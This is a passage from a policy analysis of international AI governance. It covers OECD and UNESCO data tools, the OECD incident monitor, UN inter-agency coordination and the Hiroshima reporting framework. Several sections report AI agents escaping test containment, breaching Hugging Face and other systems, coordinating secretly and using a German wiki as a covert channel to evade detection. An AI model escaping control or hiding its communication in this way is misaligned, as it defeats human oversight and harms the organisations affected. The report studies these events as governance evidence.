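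The evidence of conflict with a powerful member is also stronger for the UN than for the OECD or UNESCO. In 2024 the United States and its closest allies objected to proposals from the Secretary-General's advisers, and two of the main proposals survived in a milder form. The conflict was intermittent, since the Biden administration later supported the Compact and the Trump administration let resolution 79/325 pass. Contrary to Liu's theory, staff continued the work with money from Germany, Japan and Spain after the United States turned against it in 2026.

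The panel and the Dialogue both appear in the advisory body's draft, and a UN information page by Leila Minkara calls the panel the "direct product" of the body's recommendation. Costa Rica and Spain, not the Secretariat, then led the drafting of the resolution that created them. Governments read it closely, cut the Dialogue's ambitions, excluded military AI, and tried to limit the staff's influence on the panel. They are therefore unlikely to have missed a new role for the Secretariat, with the possible exception of ODET's place in the panel's secretariat.

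The strongest argument that states directed the process is that most governments wanted the outcome. Developing countries had been asking for a larger part in AI governance, and they hold a majority of the votes at the UN. But they also wanted a panel with closer links to governments and a stronger commitment to capacity-building, and they did not get all of that. They accepted a design closer to the one the Secretary-General's advisers had proposed.

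The Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact during the session that opens in September 2027. The United States cannot veto that decision, because the Assembly decides by vote. But the panel would still need governments or foundations to pay for its work.

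## What do the observatories and indexes do for the organisations that run them?

Collecting data on AI for others to use gives staff at the OECD and UNESCO lasting work and a reason to stay in touch with ministries. Drafting a recommendation ends when governments adopt it, but staff have to keep a database up to date. The OECD runs OECD.AI, an online observatory with a database of national policies and a monitor of AI incidents. UNESCO has its own observatory and assesses how ready countries are to apply its Recommendation.

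### How data turn into authority

A data hub starts with little power, since governments usually contribute by choice. But the organisation's staff decide what to ask and how to sort the answers. If the form has a field for a national AI strategy, a country without one has a visible gap to fill. Ministers, journalists and researchers then cite the results, and other organisations copy the categories to make their own figures comparable. By then a government gains little by withdrawing, because it would probably still appear in the comparison, with information that was outdated or supplied by someone else.

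Barnett and Finnemore counted the power to classify among the main sources of bureaucratic authority. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) gives a practical example by comparing coverage of harm to workers in the OECD's incident monitor and the AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative runs with submissions from the public. The OECD's monitor let users filter by who was affected, and a search for workers in the United States from January 2023 to August 2024 returned 600 incidents. The AI Incident Database had no such filter, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", sorted the results by hand, and found 57.

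The two totals are not comparable, partly because 35% of the OECD's cases concerned future threats. But an official searching quickly would have found plenty of evidence about workers in the OECD's monitor and very little in the other database, because only the OECD had created a category for workers.

Rankings put more pressure on governments than databases do, because a low position can embarrass a minister. UNESCO's members evidently understood this when they removed the comparative index from the Recommendation. Neither the OECD's policy database nor UNESCO's assessment ranks countries, so any pressure they exert is probably weaker.

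### Governments describe their own policies

The OECD's database covers policies from almost 70 countries, according to the OECD's history of the observatory. The database's page gives more than 80 "jurisdictions and organisations", probably because that count includes international bodies. UNESCO's Recommendation, for example, has an entry, which a "national contact point" added on 11 May 2026 and an OECD analyst updated six days later. UNESCO is not a nation, so the label is only a rough guide to who supplied the text.

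The entry for OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) has the same two labels. It summarises UNESCO's assessment of Cambodia, which found that the country had no finalised AI strategy. Because the OECD's database presents this assessment as a policy initiative, anyone who measured government activity by counting entries would add it to Cambodia's total.

Governments have good reason to add a new programme to the OECD's database but little reason to record that it later lost its funding. An OECD analyst can correct a description but would struggle to check what dozens of ministries did afterwards. The database is therefore more useful for finding out what governments have announced than what they have carried out.

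In 2026 the OECD added a guide for officials writing policy. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes it as a non-prescriptive resource, released under the GPAI name. Its AI search tool finds policy examples by meaning as well as by matching words. The OECD tested the guide's ideas in interviews and workshops in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. Contributors included Costa Rica, Italy, France, South Korea, Japan, Britain, the EU and the Inter-American Development Bank.

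The toolkit is voluntary, but a small ministry that starts from the first few search results will choose from policies that the OECD has already selected and described.

### UNESCO's readiness assessment

UNESCO says it created its Readiness Assessment Methodology because member states asked for it. They did ask, but the task was already in the experts' draft of the Recommendation. UNESCO's staff then designed the method with guidance from another expert group. According to UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*, they began with desk research to turn the Recommendation's themes into concrete indicators. UNESCO launched the method in December 2022.

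The assessment has five dimensions:

- legal and regulatory
- social and cultural
- economic
- scientific and educational
- technological and infrastructural

UNESCO hires experts in each country to carry it out, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. The experts write a report on the changes the country's institutions and rules need. In India, UNESCO worked with the government's IndiaAI Mission and the law firm Ikigai Law, and launched the report at an international AI summit in February 2026 (UNESCO, 2026). The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the work.

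UNESCO planned to have 50 countries using the method in 2023. Werner's *Global AI Ethics Observatory Expands to Drive Inclusive Governance Frameworks Worldwide* (2024) put the number at more than 55 by November 2024, and it had passed 70 by June 2025. These figures include countries that had started the assessment but not finished it. Indice Latam's *RAM Methodology* lists 14 Latin American countries as carrying out the assessment and Chile as the first in the world to complete it.

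UNESCO's work still includes rankings, even though an index was removed from the Recommendation. Its report on Chile cites other organisations' indexes, which ranked the country 36th out of 193 for online government services, 43rd for public engagement with technology and only fifth in its region for cybersecurity. UNESCO also criticises Chile's low public spending on research, which was 0.34% of national income in 2020.

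A government that helps produce its own assessment may press for a more favourable one. The critical findings on Chile and Cambodia suggest that the reports still have some value, though readers cannot see what the experts left out.

UNESCO's Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory brings the country profiles together. Werner lists its partners as the Alan Turing Institute (a British research centre), the McGovern Foundation and ITU. According to MDIA, Malta's digital innovation authority, the observatory's global statistics cover national AI strategies, private investment, patent applications and reported incidents. OECD.AI also covers strategies and incidents.

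Other organisations ask similar questions. The G20 published a *Toolkit for AI Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024), and the Digital Cooperation Organization, another intergovernmental body, has an *AI Readiness Assessment Guide* that covers strategy, regulation, infrastructure and skills. Dumitriu, in *Ethics and AI*, draws on experience as a UN inspector to warn that UN bodies "keep running on different tracks" and risk duplicating work. A ministry with three people working on AI could spend much of its time filling in surveys. In Bangladesh, at least, the UN Development Programme based its *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) on UNESCO's Recommendation rather than a competing standard.

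### How a news story becomes an AI incident

The OECD launched its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in 2023. It counts an event as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly harmed health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost entirely automated process:

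1. Event Registry, a commercial news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles. If most articles point to a different label, the event takes that label.
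4. Another model writes a title and summary, and adds tags such as the country and type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets.
5. The system finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and a model decides whether any of them describes the same event.

All of the models named in the methodology are OpenAI's, so the monitor uses one OpenAI product to help determine whether a failure by another counts as an incident. It has still recorded many such failures.

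The OECD does not independently verify the news reports, and it tells readers on the site not to treat the entries as its official views. The OECD credits the McGovern Foundation with supporting the monitor but does not state how much the foundation gave. The foundation has also supported UNESCO's observatory and the office of the UN technology envoy, so three of the four organisations have relied on it for part of their AI work.

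The OECD's expert group on incidents started the monitor. The group includes people from the Responsible AI Collaborative, whose own database was about three years older. This is another example of orchestration, and it gave the OECD help from the people best placed to criticise a new monitor.

### One breach, five entries

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, discovered an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent, which had reached some internal datasets and login credentials, but the company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

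The AI Incident Database has one record of the breach. It gives the date as 11 July, links to 12 reports and names a human editor. The OECD's monitor has at least five entries:

- *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July. One agent attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.
- *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated 28 July. Two models attacked Hugging Face and four other platforms. The tags for harm now include human rights.
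- *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), also dated 28 July. One agent attacked Hugging Face and a customer of Modal Labs, a computing company.
- *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dated 31 July. OpenAI found several escapes, but no agents left its network, which is hard to reconcile with the other entries.
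- *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), dated 6 August. The agents had secretly coordinated for months.

The last two entries contain new revelations, so listing them separately is defensible. The first three are about the same breach. They were split partly because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later coverage is likely to become a separate event. But two of the entries have the same date, so the comparison of summaries must also have failed.

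The summaries can also be badly wrong. In September, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German programming wiki and used it as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates this to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. It happened in spring 2026, according to Enterprise DNA's *A newly disclosed OpenAI agent breakout*. A researcher using the monitor to find out when agents began to escape human control would be off by two or three years.

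Another entry, *Anthropic's Claude Mitos AI Withheld Over Cybersecurity Risks and Unauthorized Access* (OECD, 2026), misspells "Mythos" as "Mitos", so a search for the correct name could miss it.

### What the totals measure

By 10 November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The entries from that week include an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian health department website, a German official's forecast of job losses over 15 years, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components, and Claude's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor recovered. The monitor's October entries list a warning about inequality from IMF and OECD officials as a hazard, so a speech by OECD staff can increase the OECD's own count. A flaw in the programming language PHP appears once as an incident and once as a hazard.

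*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two trackers earlier in the year. The OECD then had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, and the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents. Part of the gap exists because people edit the AI Incident Database and combine reports of the same event. But the database depends on a small group of enthusiasts, and 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. One of the paper's authors works for the Responsible AI Collaborative, though the paper criticises both trackers.

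A harm enters either database only if somebody notices it, blames AI for it, records it and tells a journalist or contributor. Richards, Benn and Zilka's *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that the press prefers surprising or controversial cases, and that the AI Incident Database draws almost exclusively on English-language reports. The databases are therefore likely to include a chatbot's shocking answer to an American user, but probably not a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a poorer country.

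Mengesha and colleagues also explain that a rising total does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous, because the total depends on how willing people are to report incidents and how many people use AI, as well as how often each use causes harm. If twice as many people use chatbots and twice as many come to harm, each user faces the same risk as before. The number of entries can also be far lower than the number of instances, because some entries describe a pattern across many users. In the AI Incident Database, they found two entries for 2024 in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 covered between about 10,000 and 110,000 separate instances.

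The OECD is careful about this in its analysis. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes and describes changes in media coverage, not in harm. According to the monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they are getting more attention. But politicians and journalists may quote the total without the explanation.

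Mengesha and colleagues still think the trackers are useful, because so many harms go unreported that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower limit for most kinds of harm. The argument is convincing for common harms such as fraud, but less so for a handful of famous break-ins, where duplicates could easily push the count above the true number.

### Are the tools worth having?

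Every government could use a register of other countries' policies and accidents, but a national government has little reason to pay for one. AI incidents also cross borders. The wiki was German and the agents that took it over were American, so each country's own records might have covered only part of what happened. The OECD's monitor collects such cases within days and is free to use. It contains errors, but they are easier to correct than a missing record.

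That does not prove an international secretariat has to do the work. The AI Incident Database is older and, in the Hugging Face case, tidier. The OECD and UNESCO can add access to governments, which enter their own policies in the OECD's database and open their ministries to UNESCO's assessors.

The evidence that governments take part is much stronger than the evidence that they act on the results. A law passed after a readiness report may resemble its recommendations because the report persuaded ministers or because the experts had written down what the ministry already planned. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the recommendations with government plans from before the assessment. Academic use is easier to demonstrate. Ledford criticises the OECD's monitor but relies on it for data, as do Mengesha and colleagues.

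The benefits to the organisations are clearer. The tools attract foundation money, bring in outside experts and give staff something to offer governments between negotiations. They also reinforce one another. When the OECD launched its monitor, it said the filters followed its existing framework for classifying AI systems and argued that the world would need "a central repository for all incidents". Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) set out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which the OECD presented as a global benchmark.

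Governments would lose little by leaving most of these tools today. They would lose some publicity if they stopped updating their policies on OECD.AI, and free advice if they declined UNESCO's assessment. Incident reporting could become harder to leave. The EU and California require some companies to report serious incidents, New York will do so from 2027, and Australia announced a regulator with reporting rules in November 2026, according to an entry in the monitor. If several of these jurisdictions adopt the OECD's criteria, companies will build their reporting systems around them, and changing the criteria later would be expensive. The OECD's definition of an AI system spread into law in much the same way.

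### Do they measure advanced AI risk?

The policy database and readiness assessments measure what governments have done. A country can have a strategy, an ethics committee and good universities without being able to tell whether a new model is dangerous. UNESCO's observatory comes closest to addressing that question in a case study of systems such as ChatGPT, but Dumitriu's summary of it is about inaccurate, misleading and discriminatory answers, not loss of control.

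The incident monitor records cases of AI systems escaping their operators' control, but a government could not use its tags to count them. The agent that broke into the Australian website is tagged "High-action autonomy (human-out-of-the-loop)", but so are Bulgarian software for reviewing disability decisions and the algorithms that choose posts on Facebook and Instagram. The tags on the first Hugging Face entry describe the harm as economic and reputational, which would also fit an ordinary fraud.

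A better measure would need the results of safety tests on individual models, as well as reports of failures that never reached the news. ITU's members are writing standards for testing models, the UN's scientific panel summarises published tests, and the OECD collects companies' own accounts of their safety practices under the G7's Hiroshima framework. The incident monitor uses none of this because it draws on news reports. The OECD is developing a way for people to report incidents directly and hopes to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

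Until then, the monitor can record a failure inside an AI company only after somebody makes it public. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) appeared on 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. A second entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dates the break-ins to between April and July and leaves out the January case, which Anthropic had found by then.

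## Do the secretariats divide the work or compete for it?

The OECD, UNESCO, ITU and the UN Secretariat now collect much the same information about how countries govern AI, and the roles they claim overlap elsewhere too. A ministry that has answered the OECD's survey of AI policies and hosted UNESCO's assessors may also hear from ITU, which in 2025 launched a survey of its member states' AI policies, infrastructure and training needs, following one in 2023. In May 2026 the UN Secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) opened a laboratory in Valencia to study how different countries govern AI, according to its *News and Resources*.

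| Body | Role it claims | Where the claim overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Forum for expert analysis and good practice, working with business; home of the first intergovernmental AI principles | With UNESCO on principles; with all three on tracking national policies |
| UNESCO | Leader on the ethics of AI; adviser to governments that apply its Recommendation | With the OECD on principles; with ITU and the OECD on advice and training |
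| ITU | Source of trusted AI standards; host of AI for Good; trainer of officials; joint leader of UN coordination on AI | With UNESCO and the OECD on advice and training; with ODET on coordination and global meetings |
| UN Secretariat (ODET) | Coordinator of digital work across the UN; support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | With ITU and UNESCO on coordination; with the OECD on policy analysis |

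The division of labour is clearest in technical standards, which ITU's members write and the other three bodies do not. In a submission to the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, the OECD agreed that existing standards bodies should keep a key role (OECD, 2024).

The overlap is greatest in advice to governments. In a submission, the OECD credited the UN with "undisputed expertise" in building countries' capacity, but also listed its own toolkit for public officials, its reviews of Germany and Egypt, and its dialogue with the African Union. It also offered to help develop an AI curriculum for public servants. ITU and UNESCO also train officials.

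The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) has added the most to its original role. In 2019 the panel that proposed a UN technology envoy suggested "light-touch coordination", according to the office's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*. ODET, which grew out of the envoy's office, now runs its own laboratory and publishes research.

There is a reason for some of this duplication, since an ITU survey can reach many governments that the OECD's did not. In early 2024 the OECD's database covered 70 jurisdictions, while ITU has 194 member states. But countries that belong to both organizations have to answer both surveys.

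### A working group that outlived its mandate

The heads of UN organisations meet under the Secretary-General in the Chief Executives Board for Coordination. Its High-level Committee on Programmes, made up of senior officials from the same organisations, handles policy questions. The committee created the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, led by ITU and UNESCO, in October 2020, according to the board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*. More than 50 UN bodies eventually took part, but the OECD had no seat because it is not a UN body.

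The group's task was to exchange information, build expertise inside the UN and help organisations cooperate on training for governments. It could draft a common paper for the committee to approve and the Board to endorse. Its terms of reference did not allow it to tell an organisation to drop a project or hand it to another. Some governments want to keep that limit. When member states reviewed the Board's work in 2025, one delegation insisted that nobody should impose system-wide approaches on an organisation without the consent of its governing body (United Nations, 2025).

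The group's first major product was a set of ten principles for the ethical use of AI inside UN organisations, which the Board endorsed in September 2022. The group also produced a white paper on AI governance in 2024.

ITU separately prepares a yearly compendium of UN projects on AI. The edition with 729 projects lists a contact for each. A reader might use it to find two agencies doing similar work, but neither ITU nor the working group could make the agencies combine their work. In 2025 the group turned the same information into a searchable website, the AI Resource Hub, partly to reduce duplication.

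By then the group's future was in doubt. In October 2024 ITU and UNESCO had asked the committee to let it continue for another 12 months. The other organisations agreed but asked for a narrower plan. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session* (2024), they wanted the group to concentrate on making UN policies consistent and to leave operational work and dealings with member states to forums that had a mandate for them. They also asked how the group would fit with the new digital office, and someone suggested aligning the methods that UN bodies used to assess countries' readiness for AI. Official minutes tend to be polite, so the objections may have been stronger than the report suggests.

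A year later the committee closed the group. UN Chief Executives Board (2026) explains that the committee's subsidiary groups are temporary and exist for internal coordination, and that the decision followed guidance from the Secretary-General as chair of the Board. At the same meeting, ITU and UNESCO proposed continuing the group as an independent body outside the committee. The proposal had strong support, but the committee's formal conclusion ended the old mandate without creating a new one.

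ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, by contrast, does not mention the closure. It describes the group as having "transitioned into a stable institutional coordination mechanism", with ITU and UNESCO as its secretariat. The group was still active in July 2026. According to eTrade for all, ITU coordinated preparations for the Global Dialogue and was drawing on the group's expertise.

Meanwhile, the UN had set up a Working Group on Digital Technologies, co-chaired by ITU and ODET, to follow up the Global Digital Compact. It has five subgroups, and ITU, ODET and UNESCO lead the one on AI. The older group remains separate from the AI subgroup, but the two now meet jointly. In a submission to a UN commission, ITU (2025) listed itself as co-chair of the working group, the AI subgroup and the older group.

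A third forum, the UN Group on the Information Society, also covers AI as part of its work on digital technology. UNESCO chaired the group in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #18 Digital Cooperation for Development Ungis in Action* (2025). These forums now need some coordination among themselves. To map who was doing what under the Compact, UN staff had to combine this group's list of initiatives with the Working Group on Digital Technologies' plan, according to the United Nations' *GDC Implementation Map* (2025).

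There is little evidence that Guterres closed the older group to make way for ODET, which belongs to his Secretariat. The committee had also closed its groups on data governance and future generations in 2024, once they finished their tasks, and ODET now shares the lead on AI with the two agencies it would supposedly have displaced.

The group's survival is better evidence of bureaucratic entrepreneurship, meaning staff using their own initiative to win or keep a role. ITU and UNESCO kept the group going after its parent body had ended the group's mandate. They could cite General Assembly resolution 79/325, which had named the group only weeks before as one of the resources that could support the panel and the Dialogue. ITU also cites two resolutions by its own members and a UNESCO decision that recognise the group's work. Governments may have meant these as passing references, but the references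 gave staff a substitute for the lost mandate.

### Defending territory or sharing information?

In early 2024 the Secretary-General's advisory body was deciding whether the world needed new institutions for AI. The OECD and the UN agencies each sent it an account of what already existed.

The advisory body's interim report had listed 15 functions for international AI governance, and the technology envoy's office asked the OECD to comment. OECD staff and the working party of government delegates on AI replied with a table that set existing OECD work beside every one of the 15. Five of the entries show the range:

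| Function the UN proposed | OECD work | What the OECD offered |
|---|---|---|
| Review AI policies at least every six months | Policy database, updated through a six-monthly survey | Add more UN members, possibly under joint branding |
| Scan for risks that cross borders | Expert group on AI futures | A place in the group for a UN official |
| Share information and resolve disputes | Incident monitor; national offices that handle complaints about companies | A joint second version of the monitor |
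| Give all countries access to AI's benefits | Studies of AI in health, education and other fields | Use of its studies, in an area suited to the UN |
| Maintain an emergency response, including off-switches | Exploratory work by the futures group | Possible recommendations later |

Some of this was the OECD defending its own role. It claimed relevant work even on emergency response, which it had only begun to explore. It also suggested that the UN draw on the OECD definition of an AI system, and argued that using the OECD's policy database would spare governments extra effort. The argument about the database is sound, but it also favours whichever organisation built its database first.

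Much of the submission was ordinary information-sharing, though. The UN had asked for the submission, and delegates of OECD governments considered it at two meetings, so staff were not acting alone. It credited the work of other bodies, including the European Commission and the Council of Europe, and recommended that any horizon-scanning complement the International AI Safety Report. It also proposed joint action on nine of the 15 functions.

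The OECD offered to put the UN's name on its database, so it probably wanted the UN to rely on its tools rather than stay out of AI. A joint database would have extended the OECD's data collection to non-member countries and made it harder for anyone else to start another. It is unclear whether the UN accepted any of the nine offers, but the laboratory in Valencia suggests that the UN did not leave the study of national policies to the OECD.

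The UN agencies made their case in the UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024). Two committees under the Board had commissioned it in October 2023, the same month that Guterres created the advisory body, and more than 40 UN organisations contributed. According to the Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024), the working group sent its preliminary findings to the advisory body that December, before the committee approved the full paper in March.

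The paper's main recommendation was to build on what the UN already had. The working group identified over 50 existing legal and policy instruments that could apply to AI, and noted that new treaties and institutions take a long time to create while AI develops quickly. It recommended a "networked approach", in which existing bodies cooperate, and called for larger AI observatories and more AI specialists inside the UN.

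The agencies were assessing their own record, and they concluded that others should use their services and that the UN should invest more in them. They also overstated the evidence. The working group wrote that UN bodies had "already tested" the necessary functions, including monitoring and standard-setting, but the main precedents for strong oversight come from fields such as nuclear energy, shipping and aviation. Experience inspecting reactors does little to prepare an agency to inspect AI developers. The group acknowledged part of this problem, warning that AI is more decentralised than those fields.

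The white paper advertised the secretariats' work, but it was also useful. A new advisory body with under a year to report would have needed a list of existing rules, and the working group was probably best placed to compile one. The group also looked for gaps, and ITU's Lamanauskas told the committee that one was international security.

Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO later told the committee that the advisory body's final report drew heavily on the white paper for its references to UN instruments. But the report also proposed an AI office in the UN Secretariat, so the advisory body did not accept the implication that existing institutions were enough. Governments then rejected that office. The OECD and the UN agencies had both argued for using existing institutions, and governments largely chose to do so. Because they distrusted a larger Secretariat, governments would have made the same choice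 without either document.

### Cooperation that produced something

Cooperation has gone furthest on standards, though ITU's main partners there are outside the UN. ITU works with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write standards for most other industries. Together with other standards bodies, they have produced two papers on detecting deepfakes and verifying the origin of images and video. They also hold a yearly summit on AI standards, and in Seoul in December 2025 they adopted a declaration on responsible AI.

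In July 2025 ITU launched an AI Standards Exchange Database, which lists more than 700 standards and technical publications from ITU, ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. The advisory body had proposed a standards exchange in 2024, but governments left it out of resolution 79/325 in August 2025. By then the standards bodies had their own version. Companies can use the database to find existing standards, but it doesn't require anyone to reconcile standards that conflict.

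ITU and UNESCO have jointly taught a course on AI for the public sector, with another round planned for Nairobi in May 2026. ITU, UNICEF and the UN's committee on children's rights also led the drafting of a statement on protecting children from harm by AI, and UNESCO was among the other agencies that took part. These results are modest, but the joint course replaces two separate ones.

ITU already had something similar to the Global Dialogue. At its July 2025 summit, it held an AI Governance Dialogue with 53 UN partners, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. A summary by South Africa, which chaired the parallel event on the information society, called existing forums such as AI for Good "not only relevant but indispensable". That was a useful message for ITU to pass on while governments were deciding where to hold the new UN dialogue. They scheduled the first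 one alongside ITU's 2026 summit, which let ministers attend both in one trip, and ITU kept a central role by coordinating the preparations.

In a presentation, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) lists ITU's summit and UNESCO's forum on AI ethics among the meetings that carry out the Global Digital Compact. This may be accurate, since others do most of the Compact's work, but it also lets a small office report large events as progress on its own agenda.

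Cooperation between the OECD and the UN has produced less. Both take part in GlobalPolicy.AI, a website they share with UNESCO, the World Bank, the Council of Europe and three other bodies. The site helps officials find documents from all eight in one place. In 2024 the members were meeting every few months to discuss joint reports and events. Their collaboration also led to an international competition for ideas on trust in generative AI, but no member gave up a programme in favour of another's.

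In the other examples too, the organisations cooperate most readily when they can add a shared product to what each already does. This only partly fits the theory of organisational niches. The secretariats do compete in policy surveys and advice to governments. But ITU and UNESCO, the two UN agencies that most threaten each other's work, have mostly responded by sharing chairs and courses instead of trying to push each other out.

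### What the budget crisis changed

In March 2025 Guterres launched UN80, a reform of the whole UN system prompted partly by its shortage of money. It covers savings in the Secretariat, a review of mandates, and changes to the UN's structure, including mergers. The heads of UN organisations supported all three, according to UN Chief Executives Board (2026).

A shrinking budget gives secretariats a reason to share work, because duplicate programmes become harder to defend. But it also gives each one a reason to keep its own AI programme, since it has more need of donors and AI still attracts them. ITU, for example, took a leading part in the UN-wide effort to combine technology services, and in the same spring asked its Council for more money for AI.

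UN80 has mostly dealt with AI as a tool for UN staff. ITU (2026), a report to that Council, describes the technology part of the reform, which ITU's Secretary-General leads with two UN colleagues. One aim is to combine computer systems that each organisation now runs separately. Another is to spread useful applications across agencies, starting with a system for finding experts, AI-assisted translation and conference services, and a common way of identifying people who receive aid.

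UN organisations have plenty of digital infrastructure to combine. *UN80 Initiative enters 'delivery phase'* (UN News, 2026) reports that they spend about $2.5 billion a year on it, and that Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ITU's head, told governments the main obstacles were fragmentation, funding and complicated governance rather than the technology. Many of the 28 organisations ITU surveyed, which account for over 95% of this spending, were open to sharing services such as cybersecurity but less willing to share control. Agencies that hesitate to share decisions about their computer systems are unlikely to be more willing to share decisions about AI policy, which brings them visibility and donors as well as costs.

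None of the mergers described in ITU's report would combine the AI policy work of ITU, UNESCO and ODET. The reform proposes merging two UN training institutes, and ITU says its AI courses could contribute to the UN's wider training effort. ITU and the UN Development Programme are also designing a catalogue through which governments and UN country offices could order expert help from any agency. The catalogue should show where services overlap and list a price for each. If ITU and UNESCO both listed their advice on national AI strategies, governments could compare the two for the first time, and one agency might attract few customers.

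It is harder to tell whether anyone has cut AI work, because nobody has published figures for AI staff at the three bodies before and after the cuts. ITU has protected and slightly enlarged its AI work, at least until the money for temporary staff runs out. UNESCO has not yet shown how it will distribute its losses. ODET moved existing posts onto the UN's regular budget to depend less on donors, but that budget shrank a year later.

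The review of mandates could matter more than the savings so far. In March 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on how the UN creates, carries out and reviews its mandates, and a working group of governments has until the end of April 2027 to continue this work. Earlier drafts of the resolution included criteria for merging or retiring mandates. The Assembly can apply such criteria to the AI tasks it gave the Secretariat, but the AI tasks of ITU and UNESCO came from those organizations' own members, who would have to decide separately to drop them.

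## Has the secretariats' work helped or hindered cooperation on advanced AI risk?

Governments worried about advanced AI need certain things from one another, and from the companies that build the systems, before they can act together. Organisations that can only draft, convene and publish could plausibly help with five of them:

- shared definitions, so that a rule about dangerous models covers the same models in every country
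- information from developers about what their systems can do and how they keep them under control
- agreed evaluation methods, so that two governments testing the same model get comparable results
- early warning of new dangers, soon enough to do something about them
- commitments that someone other than the company or government making them can check

| Need | What the four bodies had produced by late 2026 | What is missing |
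|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | The OECD's definition of an AI system | An agreed line between ordinary and dangerous systems |
| Information from developers | Company reports under the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct | Verification, and reports from several leading developers |
| Evaluation methods | ITU's voluntary standard for benchmarking foundation models | Safety tests that developers have to run |
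| Early warning | The OECD's incident monitor; the UN panel's reports and briefs | A channel for failures that have not reached the news |
| Checkable commitments | The Hiroshima code and the reports on it | Anyone with the task of checking |

The OECD's definition is the clearest success, because the EU and the Council of Europe reused it. Early warning is much weaker. The incident monitor depends on journalists, and the UN panel announced its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after the event. The Hiroshima reports are the closest any of the four secretariats has come to getting safety information from the companies that build the most capable models.

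### Companies report on themselves

By the initiative test, the reporting framework was state-directed, because the G7's request came before the OECD's work. G7 leaders launched a process on advanced AI at their 2023 summit in Hiroshima, and that December their ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Its 11 actions include identifying and reducing risks and reporting publicly. The G7 then asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring whether companies applied the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. OECD staff ran a pilot in the summer of 2024 and launched the framework in February 2025.

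Companies that reported in 2025 answered 39 questions, grouped into seven sections, from the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. Several bear directly on severe risks. The OECD asked how a company tests a model before moving it beyond development, how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and how it shares information about incidents. But none of the questions mentioned biological weapons or loss of human control, and the OECD did not ask how dangerous a model would have to be for the company to hold it back. The OECD also let each company decide what counts as a risk, since the opening question is how the company defines and classifies risks.

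Another question was when testing takes place in secure environments, "if at all, and how". Anthropic's security tests went wrong in 2026, a year after it filed its first report, because a partner's test environment was misconfigured without Anthropic's knowledge. An honest answer could have described the company's policy but not this problem. Governments can learn from a report that a company has a procedure without learning whether it works.

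By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, from 44 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have reported, but Meta and xAI have not. Mistral, the leading French developer, pledged in May 2026 to report but was not among the 44. Reporting companies must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD's AI Recommendation. This excludes companies based in China, which build the best models with downloadable weights.

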